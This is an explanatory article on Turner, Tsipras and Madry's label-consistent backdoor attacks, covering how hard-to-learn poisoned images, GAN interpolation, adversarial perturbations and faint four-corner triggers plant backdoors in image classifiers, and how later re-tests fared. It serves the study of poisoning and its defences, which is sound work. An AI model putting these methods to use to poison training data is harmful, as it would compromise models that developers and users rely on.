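# Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks: Turner, Tsipras and Madry on poisoning neural networks with correctly labelled data

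## Backdoors, poisoned training data and the problem of wrong labels

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The trained model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model returns an answer the attacker chose in advance. The attacker can do this without touching the model, by slipping a small number of altered examples into its training data. This is called data poisoning.

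In the standard form of the attack, most of the altered examples carry wrong labels. A photograph of a truck might be labelled "bird", and anyone who looked through the data could notice the mistake. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) planted backdoors in an image classifier using poisoned images that all looked correctly labelled. They made the images hard to learn from their content, so the network learned the trigger instead. Inspecting the training data is the most obvious protection against poisoning, but a person who only checks that each label fits its picture would miss these images.

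Turner, Tsipras and Madry worked at MIT (Alexander Turner is not the alignment researcher Alexander Matt Turner). Their work first circulated in 2018 as a manuscript called *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*. Other researchers cited it well before the title changed; *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (May 2019), for example, lists it among recent backdoor attacks. Turner and colleagues posted the retitled version on arXiv on 5 December 2019. Their repository, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks code* (2019), contains the open-source code for the experiments and the altered images. "Label-consistent" means the same as "clean-label", the older term that most of the field still uses.

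### How a classifier learns, and where an attacker gets in

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes the pixels of an image and gives each possible class a probability, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. Before training, its answers are no better than guesses. Training improves them using images that somebody has already labelled.

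The improvement works through a loss function, a number that measures how badly the model does on one image and its label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives the label a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training searches for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all *n* labelled images:

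$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{L(\theta; x_1, y_1) + \dots + L(\theta; x_n, y_n)}{n}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $x_1$ is the first image and $y_1$ its label, and so on up to the last pair. In practice the training program takes a small random batch of images, works out which way to shift each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, shifts them all slightly and repeats with another batch. Turner and colleagues used batches of 50 images and 100,000 steps, so the network went through each of the 50,000 training images about a hundred times.

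The formula has no term for where an image came from or whether its label is correct, so a wrong label affects the parameters in the same way as a right one. Developers could reduce this problem by collecting and checking every example themselves, but large datasets are expensive to put together, and developers commonly draw on many sources they have no particular reason to trust. When the errors are accidental, a few bad examples only slightly reduce accuracy.

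Many earlier poisoning attacks added outliers to the training data to lower a model's accuracy across the board. Turner and colleagues point out that such attacks tended to be limited to simple models, such as linear classifiers. A large neural network can memorise a few odd examples and remain just as accurate on everything else. A backdoor attack exploits this capacity by getting the network to memorise a trigger.

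### The standard backdoor attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack for users who outsource training because it takes a lot of computing power. The user sends the network design and the data to an outside company, which returns the trained parameters. The user then tests the model on a private set of images and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. A dishonest company therefore has to return a model that is accurate on clean images and wrong only when the trigger is present.

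Their first demonstration used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The procedure is simple:

1. The attacker picks a random share of the training images.
2. The attacker makes copies of them and adds the trigger to each copy. In one version the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, in another a small pattern of bright pixels. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident.
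3. The attacker changes the label of each copy to the one that the model should give when it sees the trigger.
4. The attacker adds the copies to the training set and trains the network on everything.

The attack works because the trigger is the only feature that always appears with the new label in the poisoned images. The rest of their content varies and generally fits some other label. To reduce the loss on these images, training has to produce parameters that respond to the trigger. Clean images never contain the trigger, so this response doesn't increase the loss on them. Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the network's first layer appeared to do nothing except detect the trigger.

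They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label with the single-pixel trigger. In the attack's least successful combination, the network failed to give the attacker's label on 0.09% of the images with the trigger. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data, which was about 99.5% accurate. A user who tested the model on clean digits would have had no reason to reject it.

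The second demonstration had more potential to hurt people. Gu and colleagues trained a detector for US traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note. The detector made this mistake on 90.3% of the altered stop signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Some of the damage survived retraining. When they adapted another backdoored US detector to Swedish signs, the new model was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger.

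### Seventy-five images, most of them mislabelled

An attacker who runs the whole training process has little need to limit the number of poisoned images. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues reported success with poisoned copies making up 10% of the training set, and they did not look closely at how few were needed. The number matters much more to an attacker who can only contribute data. Xinyun Chen and others adapted the attack to that setting later in 2017, and Turner and colleagues study the same setting.

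Turner and colleagues repeated the standard attack on CIFAR-10 to find out how many poisoned images it needs. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird, dog and frog, with 5,000 training images per class. The trigger was a black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels in a corner, and the network was a residual network, a common type of image classifier. About 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the 50,000 training images, were enough to plant the backdoor, a far smaller share than in the digit experiments.

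Most of these 75 images, however, are obviously mislabelled, because the attacker picks them at random and gives them all the target label. With ten classes of equal size, about nine in ten random picks come from another class, so some 67 of the 75 are wrongly labelled. When the target label is "bird", most of the poisoned images show vehicles or other animals. Turner and colleagues found that even a rudimentary filter brings many such images to the top of a list for human inspection, where a reviewer can see at a glance that the labels are wrong.

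How serious this is depends on whether anyone inspects the data. Many datasets are too large for a person to check in full, and 75 bad images could easily go unnoticed in an unfiltered set of 50,000. But an attacker cannot count on that, and must also be able to set the labels. If the developer's staff or an outside service labels the images, an attacker who only supplies pictures cannot label a truck as a bird.

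### What the attacker knows and controls

In Turner and colleagues' paper, the attacker influences training only through the data. The attacker chooses a target label and a trigger, prepares a limited number of image-label pairs and gets them into the training set. The victim then trains the model as usual. Once the model is in use, the attacker must be able to add the trigger to any image they want the model to misclassify.

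Turner and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the network's design and training procedure, and has access to data of the same kind as the victim's. They argue that this is realistic because most developers use the same few standard designs and public datasets exist for most types of image. They also tested a weaker attacker, who has images from a different dataset and only approximate knowledge of the network.

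The assumption about data is the more doubtful of the two. In the released code, the poisoned images replace originals in the CIFAR-10 training set, which assumes that the attacker already has the images the victim will train on. *Narcissus* (2023), which presents a later clean-label attack, criticizes existing methods more generally because their success depended largely on access to the complete training set, which is often difficult or impossible to get in practice.

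To measure how well an attack works, Turner and colleagues use the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{N\big(y \neq c \text{ and } f(T(x)) = c\big)}{N\big(y \neq c\big)}$$

In this expression, $x$ is a test image, $y$ is its true label, $T(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added, $f$ is the trained model, $c$ is the target label, and $N$ is the number of test images that meet the condition in brackets. The formula gives the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label once the trigger is added. It excludes images from the target class because the model should give them that label anyway. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 9,000 of them outside any given class, so a success rate of 50% means that the model assigns 4,500 of those 9,000 to the target label when they carry the trigger.

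A model without a backdoor would still score above zero on this measure, because it sometimes misclassifies inputs from other classes as the target class. A model with 92% accuracy whose errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes would score just under 1%. Success rates of a few per cent are therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

The released code uses a slightly different calculation. It takes the test images that the model does not classify as the target class before the trigger is added, whatever their true label, and counts how many switch to the target class afterwards. The two results should be close as long as the model is accurate on clean images. They can differ in the extreme case where the attacker poisons every training image of the target class, because the model then misclassifies that whole class when the trigger is absent, and the code includes those images too.

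The paper calls an attack label-consistent if all the poisoned images it adds to the training set "appear *correctly labeled* to a human". The definition sets no numerical limit on how far an image may differ from the original, so a person has to judge whether the label fits. It also concerns only the label, so an image of a bird with a conspicuous black-and-white square in the corner is label-consistent if it is labelled "bird", even though an inspector might well wonder about the square. Turner and colleagues treat the visibility of the trigger as a separate problem.

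### Backdoors and targeted poisoning

Attacks with correct labels already existed when Turner and colleagues wrote, but they had a different aim. The best known comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues first posted in April 2018 and which introduced the term "clean-label" for such attacks. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test image, such as the face of one person at a security desk. The attacker can leave a harmless-looking picture on the web, wait for a data-collection program to pick it up, and rely on an honest labeller to label it correctly.

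The method starts with the chosen test image *t* and an ordinary image *b* from the class into which the attacker wants *t* to fall. It then searches for a poisoned image *p* that resembles both of them, in different senses:

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|_2^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, its internal summary of an image. The first term brings the poisoned image's activations close to those of *t*. The second keeps the image looking like *b* to a person, and β sets the balance between the two terms. During training, the network has to shift the boundary between the classes to fit this image with the label of *b*, and *t*, whose activations are close by, tends to end up on the same side as the poisoned image.

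Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack in an easy setting, where a pre-trained network had to learn only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran it 1,099 times, each with a different test image, and a single poisoned image succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. Training all the layers made the attack much harder. On CIFAR-10, they needed about 50 poisoned images to change the prediction on one test image. Success rates reached at most 60%, and only when they added a "watermark" to the poisoned images.

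The attacker never alters the chosen image, which Shafahi and colleagues present as an advantage over backdoors, because those require somebody to alter the input when the model is in use. One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also counted the absence of a trigger among its original features, and *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* separates the two kinds of attack in the same way. Which one is more dangerous depends on whether the attacker can tamper with the camera or the picture at the moment of use. A backdoor is useless to an attacker without that access, but an attacker who has it gets far more from a backdoor, because it works on any image that carries the trigger, including images that did not exist when the attacker poisoned the data.

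Turner and colleagues could not simply borrow the existing clean-label methods, because those methods move the decision boundary around one known image, whereas a backdoor has to make the network associate a pattern with a label wherever the pattern appears. In the standard attack the wrong labels forced that association, so without them Turner and colleagues needed another way to produce it.

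## Why hard-to-learn images make a network rely on the trigger

The simplest way to avoid wrong labels is to add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. If the target label is "bird", the attacker takes photographs of birds, puts the pattern in the corner and leaves the labels alone. Turner and colleagues tried this first, and it mostly failed. Even when they poisoned 25% of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. Below 300 images the attack was ineffective, whereas the standard attack, which mislabels images, needed only about 75.

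According to Turner and colleagues, the failure occurs because the network can fit the poisoned images without using the trigger. A photograph of a bird already contains everything the network needs to classify it as a bird, and the network learns the same features from thousands of clean photographs in the training set. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the same explanation for text, where the words of a correctly labelled example already fit the label.

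Later experiments show that the failure is common but not universal. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, tried the same approach with two less visible triggers on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They poisoned 80% of the target class, but the success rate was only about 1% to 2%. This is partly because the triggers differ from image to image and are harder to learn than a fixed pattern. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, used a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10 and reached a success rate on one target class of 31% with 5% of the class poisoned and 78% with 20%. On a set of traffic signs, however, the rate stayed at about 6% whatever share of the class they poisoned. The success of the simple approach seems to depend a good deal on the dataset, the class and the way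 the victim trains the network.

### A worked example

Turner and colleagues' remedy is to make the poisoned images hard to classify from their content. The reason this helps lies in how training adjusts a network. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the push that one image gives to the score of its labelled class has a simple form, which the University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression*, a set of lecture notes, derives:

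$$\text{push on the score} = 1 - p, \qquad \text{push on the weight of feature } j = (1 - p)\, x_j$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the labelled class, $x_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the image, and the weight links this feature to the class. Suppose one feature detects the trigger, with a value of 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Every poisoned image then contributes its full update to this feature's weight, while clean images contribute nothing.

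The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Take two poisoned photographs, both labelled "bird":

- The model already gives the ordinary photograph a 0.98 probability of being a bird. The push is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02.
- The model gives the hard photograph only a 0.10 probability of being a bird. The push is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, which is 45 times as large.

Training on the hard photograph also raises the "bird" weights of its other features. But those features occur in clean images too, and if they are typical of trucks, training on thousands of clean truck images lowers their "bird" weights again. No clean image contains the trigger, so nothing counteracts the increase in its weight.

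Suppose training continues until the model gives both photographs a 99% probability of being a bird, and the trigger's weight supplies the whole increase. The odds of "bird" for the ordinary photograph rise from 49:1 to 99:1, so the trigger only has to roughly double them. For the hard photograph, they rise from 1:9 to 99:1, so the trigger has to multiply them by 891. The attacker then adds the trigger to a photograph of a truck that had a 1% probability of being a bird. The trigger learned from ordinary photographs raises that probability to about 2%, and the model still classifies the truck correctly, while the trigger learned from hard photographs raises it to 90%.

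A real network is more complicated, because training changes its features as well as the weights on them. The main point still holds, though, since the usual loss functions, as Turner and colleagues note, give more influence to images on which the model does badly. This also explains why the standard attack is strong. A truck labelled "bird" is an extremely hard example of a bird, so it has a large influence on training from the start.

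### Images that are hard to begin with

If difficulty is what matters, the attack should also improve when the attacker picks difficult images without changing their content. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by adding the trigger to unusual images of the target class. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 class poisoned, the success rate rose from 31% for randomly chosen images to between 76% and 90%, depending on how they identified the hard ones. They also tested easy images, using the trigger from *Narcissus* and 25 poisoned images. The success rate was 13% for easy images, 56% for random ones and 90% for hard ones.

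These results are good evidence for the principle, since the images in each comparison differed only in how typical they were of their class. But the effect was small on the traffic signs, where choosing hard images raised the corner pattern's success rate only from about 6% to at most 10% when 5% of the class carried the pattern. Hard images are also not strictly necessary. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a success rate of about 96% on CIFAR-10 by adding a different fixed trigger to 20 otherwise unaltered images of the target class.

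### Interpolation with a generative network

Turner and colleagues made their own hard-to-learn images in two ways, one of which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN contains a generator, which turns a list of numbers called a latent code into an image, and a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic. Nearby codes usually produce similar images, so moving gradually from one code to another gradually changes one image into another.

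The attacker starts with an image $x_1$ from the target class, such as a frog, and an image $x_2$ from another class, such as a horse. Because a GAN only turns codes into images, the attacker has to search for the code whose image comes closest to each photograph:

$$z_i = \arg\min_{z} \; \|x_i - G(z)\|_2$$

$G(z)$ is the image that the generator produces from code $z$, and the double bars measure the distance between two images as the square root of the summed squared differences in their pixel values. Turner and colleagues used 1,000 small adjustments to find each code. The attacker then moves part of the way from the frog's code to the horse's and generates the image at that point:

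$$x = G\big((1 - \tau)\, z_1 + \tau\, z_2\big)$$

At τ = 0 the result is a reconstruction of the frog, and at τ = 1 it is a reconstruction of the horse. (This follows the paper's figures. The paper's formula swaps the two codes, and *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a review by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), repeats the swapped version.) Finally, the attacker adds the trigger and labels the image "frog".

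As Li and colleagues explain, τ must be large enough to make the main features of the original image useless to the classifier, but small enough that a person still agrees with the label. Turner and colleagues chose 0.2, at which all the images they inspected still matched their labels.

The reconstruction is never perfect, so even an image at τ = 0 differs from the original photograph. To improve the quality, Turner and colleagues trained the GAN on only the two classes they were interpolating between, although a single GAN for all classes gave similar results. They also tried a cruder method that blends the pixels of the two images directly, without a GAN. The result resembles a double exposure, whereas the GAN can produce one coherent picture with features of both classes.

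### Adversarial perturbation

The other method starts from the original photograph and changes its pixels slightly so as to make a classifier's loss as large as possible. Attackers normally use such adversarial perturbations against a finished model, to make it misclassify an image. Turner and colleagues used them on training images. For an image $x$ with its correct label $y$, the perturbed image is

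$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon} L(x', y; \theta)$$

The formula gives the image $x'$ with the highest loss among all images within a distance ε of the original, where $p$ specifies how distance is measured. The parameters θ belong to a classifier that the attacker has already trained, and they stay fixed during the search. The attacker adds the trigger after perturbing the image and keeps the original label.

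No formula gives the best perturbation, so Turner and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. Each step changes the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If this takes the image beyond the permitted distance, the method moves it back to the boundary. They ran 100 steps for each image. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey that Tsipras and Madry co-wrote, this pushes images of the target class towards other classes and so makes them harder to learn.

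The attacker needs a separate classifier because the victim's does not exist yet when the attacker prepares the data. The method relies on transfer, which means that a perturbation that raises one model's loss often raises the loss of others, even when their designs differ.

Turner and colleagues also used an adversarially trained classifier, which is one trained on perturbed images so that small perturbations no longer fool it. An ordinary classifier can depend on faint patterns that people cannot see, and a perturbation can raise its loss by disturbing only those patterns. Zhu and colleagues point out that an adversarially trained classifier depends mostly on features that really belong to the object, so the perturbation has to interfere with those features. Turner and colleagues briefly give their own reason, which is that large perturbations from such a model are more likely to "resemble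 the target class". By "target class" they apparently mean the wrong class towards which the perturbation pushes the image, since they write later that perturbations introduce features of an incorrect class.

They set the bound at ε = 300 in the ℓ2 norm, the same measure of distance as in the search for latent codes, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 255. The figure sounds enormous, but it covers the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If the perturbation changes all of them equally, each value changes by

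$$\frac{300}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 5.4$$

out of 255, or about 2% of the range. The bound doesn't require an even spread. A perturbation confined to a tenth of the values could change each of them by about 17. Turner and colleagues also tried ℓ2 bounds of 600 and 1,200, as well as the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to any single value, with bounds of 8, 16 and 32. Larger perturbations made the attack stronger but the labels less plausible.

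Such perturbations weaken the content of an image without erasing it. Zhu and colleagues perturbed every training image in their ImageNet subset, again using an adversarially trained model, and trained new networks on the result. With changes of up to 16 out of 255 per pixel value, one network's accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 86.0% to 76.7%, and another's fell from 79.8% to 64.8%. A network can evidently still learn a lot from perturbed images when it has nothing easier to use, but in the attack it can use the trigger, which is easier to learn.

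The method does not work on every kind of data. *Boosting clean label backdoor attacks on graph classification* (2025) found that perturbations failed to suppress the ordinary features of graphs, which represent things like molecules as linked points. Models that classify graphs pass information along the links, which amplifies the features the attacker is trying to weaken.

### Why perturbation worked better than interpolation

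Perturbed images worked better as poison than interpolated ones, especially when Turner and colleagues allowed large changes. This surprised them, because both methods produce images that are hard to classify. They conjecture that the images are hard for different reasons. Interpolated images tend to be blurry and to lack strong features of any class, so the network can classify them by learning only a weak association between the trigger and the target label. That association is too weak to override the clear features of another class in a test image. Perturbed images contain strong features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to give the target label despite them, as it must when the attacker adds the trigger to a test image.

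To extend the earlier illustration, suppose a blurred image gives "bird" a probability of 10%, like each of the other nine classes, while a perturbed image that resembles a truck gives it 1%. To raise the probability of "bird" to 99%, the trigger has to multiply its odds by 891 for the blurred image and by 9,801 for the perturbed one. On a very clear photograph of a truck, where "bird" starts at 0.1%, the trigger learned from the blurred image raises it to only 47%, while the one learned from the perturbed image raises it to about 91%.

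To investigate the conjecture, Turner and colleagues replaced both methods with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount that averages zero. They added the noise to poisoned images of dogs before applying the trigger. A little noise generally improved the attack, but a lot made it ineffective. This fits their account, because slightly noisy images are harder to classify but still contain most of their original features, while very noisy images contain almost no features that the network could use instead of the trigger.

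The experiment is useful mainly because it rules out the simplest version of the principle, that harder images always make better poison. It supports the conjecture only indirectly. Random noise does not introduce features of a wrong class, so the experiment cannot show that such features give perturbation its advantage. Heavy noise may also weaken the attack for another reason. If only images with the target label are very noisy, the network can learn to recognise the noise and rely less on the trigger. The attack would then fail on test images, which carry the trigger but no noise. Traces left by a GAN in interpolated images might have a similar effect. The paper does not compare blurred and perturbed images that are equally hard to classify, which would be a more direct test.

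### Loss with and without the trigger

To see what the network had learned about the poisoned images, Turner and colleagues also poisoned 300 automobile images with perturbations of ε = 300 and recorded the loss on them throughout training, both with and without the trigger. With the trigger, the loss was about the same as on clean images and often much lower. Without it, the loss stayed high until the end of training. They found the same pattern when they targeted the other classes.

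The comparison is informative because each pair of images is identical except for the trigger. The network classified perturbed automobile images correctly with the trigger but did badly on them without it, even though it was accurate on ordinary test images. This is strong evidence for Turner and colleagues' conclusion that the network relied heavily on the trigger for these images.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the difficulty of the images caused the network to rely on the trigger. The perturbations were designed to raise the loss, so we would expect some of the high loss without the trigger even in a network that had never seen it. Measuring the loss on poisoned but unperturbed images, and on perturbed images in a network trained without any trigger, would help separate the effects, but the paper reports neither measurement. The comparison of success rates provides some of the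 missing evidence, since larger perturbations led to more successful attacks. The loss experiment covers only perturbed images, so it doesn't show why perturbation works better than interpolation.

A network can have a high loss without the trigger and still represent the rest of the picture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, estimated how much information about each image reaches a network's last hidden layer during training. In the standard attack with wrong labels, the network quickly learned to use the trigger as a shortcut to the target label, but its internal representation still included the image's original content.

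The trigger and the content may be harder to separate when the labels are correct. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) examined the internal features behind backdoors in language models. In the clean-label attacks, at least 23 of the 60 most influential features also contributed to the model's normal work, and the backdoor was less likely to be an isolated component than in attacks with wrong labels. Turner and colleagues' loss curves do not show whether this is also true of their image classifier, because they measure only how well the network fits each image, not which internal features it uses.

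## How well the attack worked, and what happened when others re-tested it

Turner and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network. They targeted each of the ten classes in turn and poisoned between 20 and 5,000 of its training images. They give these amounts as percentages of the target class, which can make them look larger than they are. Poisoning 6% of a class means altering 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set.

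| Poisoned images | Share of the target class | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 300 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 10% |

The first experiments used a fully visible black-and-white trigger in one corner and no data augmentation (randomly flipping and cropping training images to improve accuracy). Under these conditions, 75 perturbed images were enough for a success rate above 50% on half of the classes. The standard attack, which uses wrong labels, needs about as many.

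A success rate of 50% is a modest threshold, since the attack still fails on half the images, and for half of the classes 75 poisoned images were not enough to reach it. Larger perturbations would have raised the success rate but made the labels less believable, so Turner and colleagues chose a bound of ε = 300 as a compromise after looking at the images.

### Accuracy on clean images

Poisoning had no apparent effect on accuracy. The networks classified 92% of clean test images correctly when trained with augmentation and 87% without it.

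The one exception came when Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. The network could then no longer recognise that class without the trigger. Wu, Chen and colleagues reported a similar result in the supplementary material of *BackdoorBench* (2022), a benchmark that compares many backdoor attacks and defences under common settings. They used a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, and poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, as many images as one class contains. Accuracy was 86.87%, against 96.56% for a network trained on clean data. The difference is almost exactly what we would expect if the network could no longer recognise one of the ten classes.

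The attack success rate in that test was 99.84%, but this is weak evidence that hard-to-learn images matter. If every image of a class carries the trigger, the network can learn to depend on it even when the images are easy to learn. Another attack in the same test, which added a wave pattern to correctly labelled images without first making them harder to classify, had a success rate of 92.60% with almost the same loss of accuracy.

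### A fainter trigger

Turner and colleagues made the trigger fainter so that the poisoned images would be less conspicuous. They added a fixed amount, the trigger amplitude, to the corner pixels where the pattern is white and subtracted it where the pattern is black, rather than replacing the pixels. At an amplitude of 16, a pixel value of 100 becomes 116 or 84. Values are kept between 0 and 255, so an amplitude of 255 gives the original black-and-white pattern.

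They tested amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255 with dogs as the target class. With 75 poisoned images, the fainter triggers did not work. With 300, the attack succeeded even at an amplitude of 16. Each doubling of the amplitude from 16 to 64 raised the success rate by about the same amount, and the rate then stayed roughly level up to 255. A trigger at a quarter of full strength was therefore about as effective as the original if the attacker poisoned enough images.

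Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *BackdoorBench*, also varied the amplitude of the label-consistent trigger, on a scale from 0.1 to 1. The attack's success rate fell significantly when the amplitude was below 0.2. If 1 stands for full strength, 0.2 is an amplitude of about 51, well above the faintest trigger in the original paper. Both results show that a fainter trigger weakens the attack, but they differ on how faint it can be. The number of poisoned images may explain some of the difference.

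In some situations, nobody checks the inputs once the model is in use, so only the training images need to pass inspection. The attacker can then train the network on a faint, low-amplitude trigger and show it the full-strength one later. Turner and colleagues tried this on all ten classes, using networks trained with augmentation and a trigger in all four corners. Wherever the faint trigger had a success rate above 20%, the full-strength trigger raised it to nearly 100%.

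The lower success rates can understate how compromised a network is. An attacker who can use a conspicuous trigger has almost complete control over a network that responds to a faint trigger only a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a different attack, which blends a picture into the whole image. Networks trained on a weak version of the trigger also responded to stronger versions, but networks trained on a strong version did not respond readily to weaker ones.

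### Data augmentation and the four-corner trigger

Augmentation is a problem for the attacker because it changes images that already contain the trigger. A left-right flip moves a trigger from the right corner to the left, and a crop can cut part of it off. The attacker later puts the trigger in its usual corner, but it may have appeared there intact in only some of the training images.

Turner and colleagues responded by copying the pattern into all four corners, mirroring each copy to match its position. Flipping the image then leaves the corner patterns unchanged, and a crop that damages the pattern on one side leaves it intact on the other.

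Turner, Tsipras and Madry compared the one-corner and four-corner triggers with frogs as the target class. Without augmentation, the number of corners made little difference. With random flips and crops of two pixels, the one-corner trigger became essentially ineffective, while the four-corner trigger worked better than it had without augmentation. They conjecture that augmentation makes the images harder to learn overall, so the network relies more on the trigger. This fits their account of the attack, but they did not test it separately.

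The four-corner result is more relevant in practice because few developers would train without augmentation, which raised accuracy from 87% to 92% in these experiments. When Turner and colleagues combined the four-corner trigger with an amplitude of 16 and trained with augmentation, the attack needed at least 300 poisoned images, four times as many as in the first experiments but still only 0.6% of the training set.

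### Attackers who know less

For their weaker attacker, Turner and colleagues computed the perturbations on a VGG network. They chose VGG because it is perhaps the least similar to a residual network and because perturbations tend to transfer poorly between the two. They trained it on 50,000 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and image size as CIFAR-10.

The attack was weaker when the attacker lacked full knowledge, but it still worked and did much better than adding the trigger to unaltered images. Blending pixels directly with images from CINIC-10 was generally less effective than interpolating with a GAN, but better than leaving the images unaltered.

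These tests show that the attacker does not need a copy of the victim's network. They provide less evidence about what access to data the attacker needs, because the altered images came from the CIFAR-10 training set. If an attacker instead contributed new photographs to a dataset, the victim might also hold clean copies of similar images, or might collect only a few of the poisoned ones.

### An independent test

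The main outside test came from Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues at the University of Maryland. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), they re-created several poisoning attacks and then changed one condition at a time. Their version of the label-consistent attack, based on the 2018 manuscript, used 500 poisoned images, a three-by-three-pixel pattern in the lower right corner, and perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255.

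They also measured success differently, running 100 trials rather than testing one network on thousands of images. In each trial, they trained a new network, chose a target class at random, and checked whether a single random image with the trigger received the target label. Their success rate is therefore an average over classes, and a result near 86% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

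| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attack as re-created | 86% |
| Victim uses a ResNet-18, a more common network | 80% |
| Trigger of five by five pixels | 97% |
| Trigger of eight by eight pixels | 100% |
| Perturbation bound of 8 instead of 16 | 10% |
| Different pattern of three by three pixels | 2% |
| Normalisation and augmentation during training | 1% |

The first two rows support the original paper. Another group got the attack to work, and it worked almost as well on a network that developers use in practice. Schwarzschild and colleagues described the attack as fragile because of the results in the last three rows. One success in 100 trials is no more than a clean network would produce by chance.

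The attack also scored 1% on the standard benchmark they proposed for networks trained from scratch. The benchmark allows 500 poisoned images and any trigger of five by five pixels, limits changes to 8 out of 255, and trains with augmentation. The attack succeeded in none of 100 trials on a ResNet-18, one on a MobileNetV2 and two on a VGG11. Only one of the six attacks compared scored above 3%. That attack uses no trigger and averaged 26%.

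### How much of the criticism applies

Turner and colleagues had already found that a one-corner trigger is essentially ineffective under augmentation, so the 1% result with augmentation does not contradict their work. Schwarzschild and colleagues credit the original work with testing augmentation, but their re-creation used the one-corner trigger and left out the four-corner version, which was meant to solve the problem. Their result confirms that the simplest version of the attack fails against ordinary training, but they didn't test whether the four-corner version would fail too. The benchmark score has the same limitation, because the benchmark's rules provide for a single square patch.

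The result for the tighter bound is harder to dismiss because Schwarzschild and colleagues obtained it without augmentation. The original experiments had also found that smaller perturbations weaken the attack, but a fall from 86% to 10% is very steep.

It is also puzzling. If every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8, the total distance in the ℓ2 norm is

$$8 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 443$$

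which is more than the 300 that Turner and colleagues allowed in their main experiments. By this measure their perturbations were smaller, and yet they succeeded on many classes with far fewer images. One possible reason is that an ℓ2 bound lets the perturbation make large changes where they do most damage, while a limit on each value forces it to spread out.

A fainter trigger may be another reason. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues' description of the attack, the bound applies to the finished image, including the patch. If so, cutting the bound from 16 to 8 also limited the trigger's amplitude in the training images to 8, half that of the faintest trigger in the original paper. The 86% result would then fit the earlier finding that an amplitude of 16 works with 300 or more images, and the 10% result would reflect both a weaker perturbation and a fainter trigger. An experiment that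 varied the two separately could settle this.

Researchers set the bound to keep poisoned images close to the originals, but a real attacker could ignore it if nobody noticed the larger changes. Its practical importance therefore depends on who inspects the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that some supposedly clean-label attacks visibly distort images, although their examples come from two other methods.

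The choice of pattern is a weakness in the evidence but less of an obstacle for an attacker. Schwarzschild and colleagues took the patch from another attack, shrank it from eight by eight pixels to three by three, and saw the success rate drop to 2%. The original results may therefore depend on a pattern with strong contrast, and other small marks may not work. However, the attacker chooses the pattern and can test several on their own network before poisoning any data. The attacker does not have this control over augmentation, because the victim decides whether to use it.

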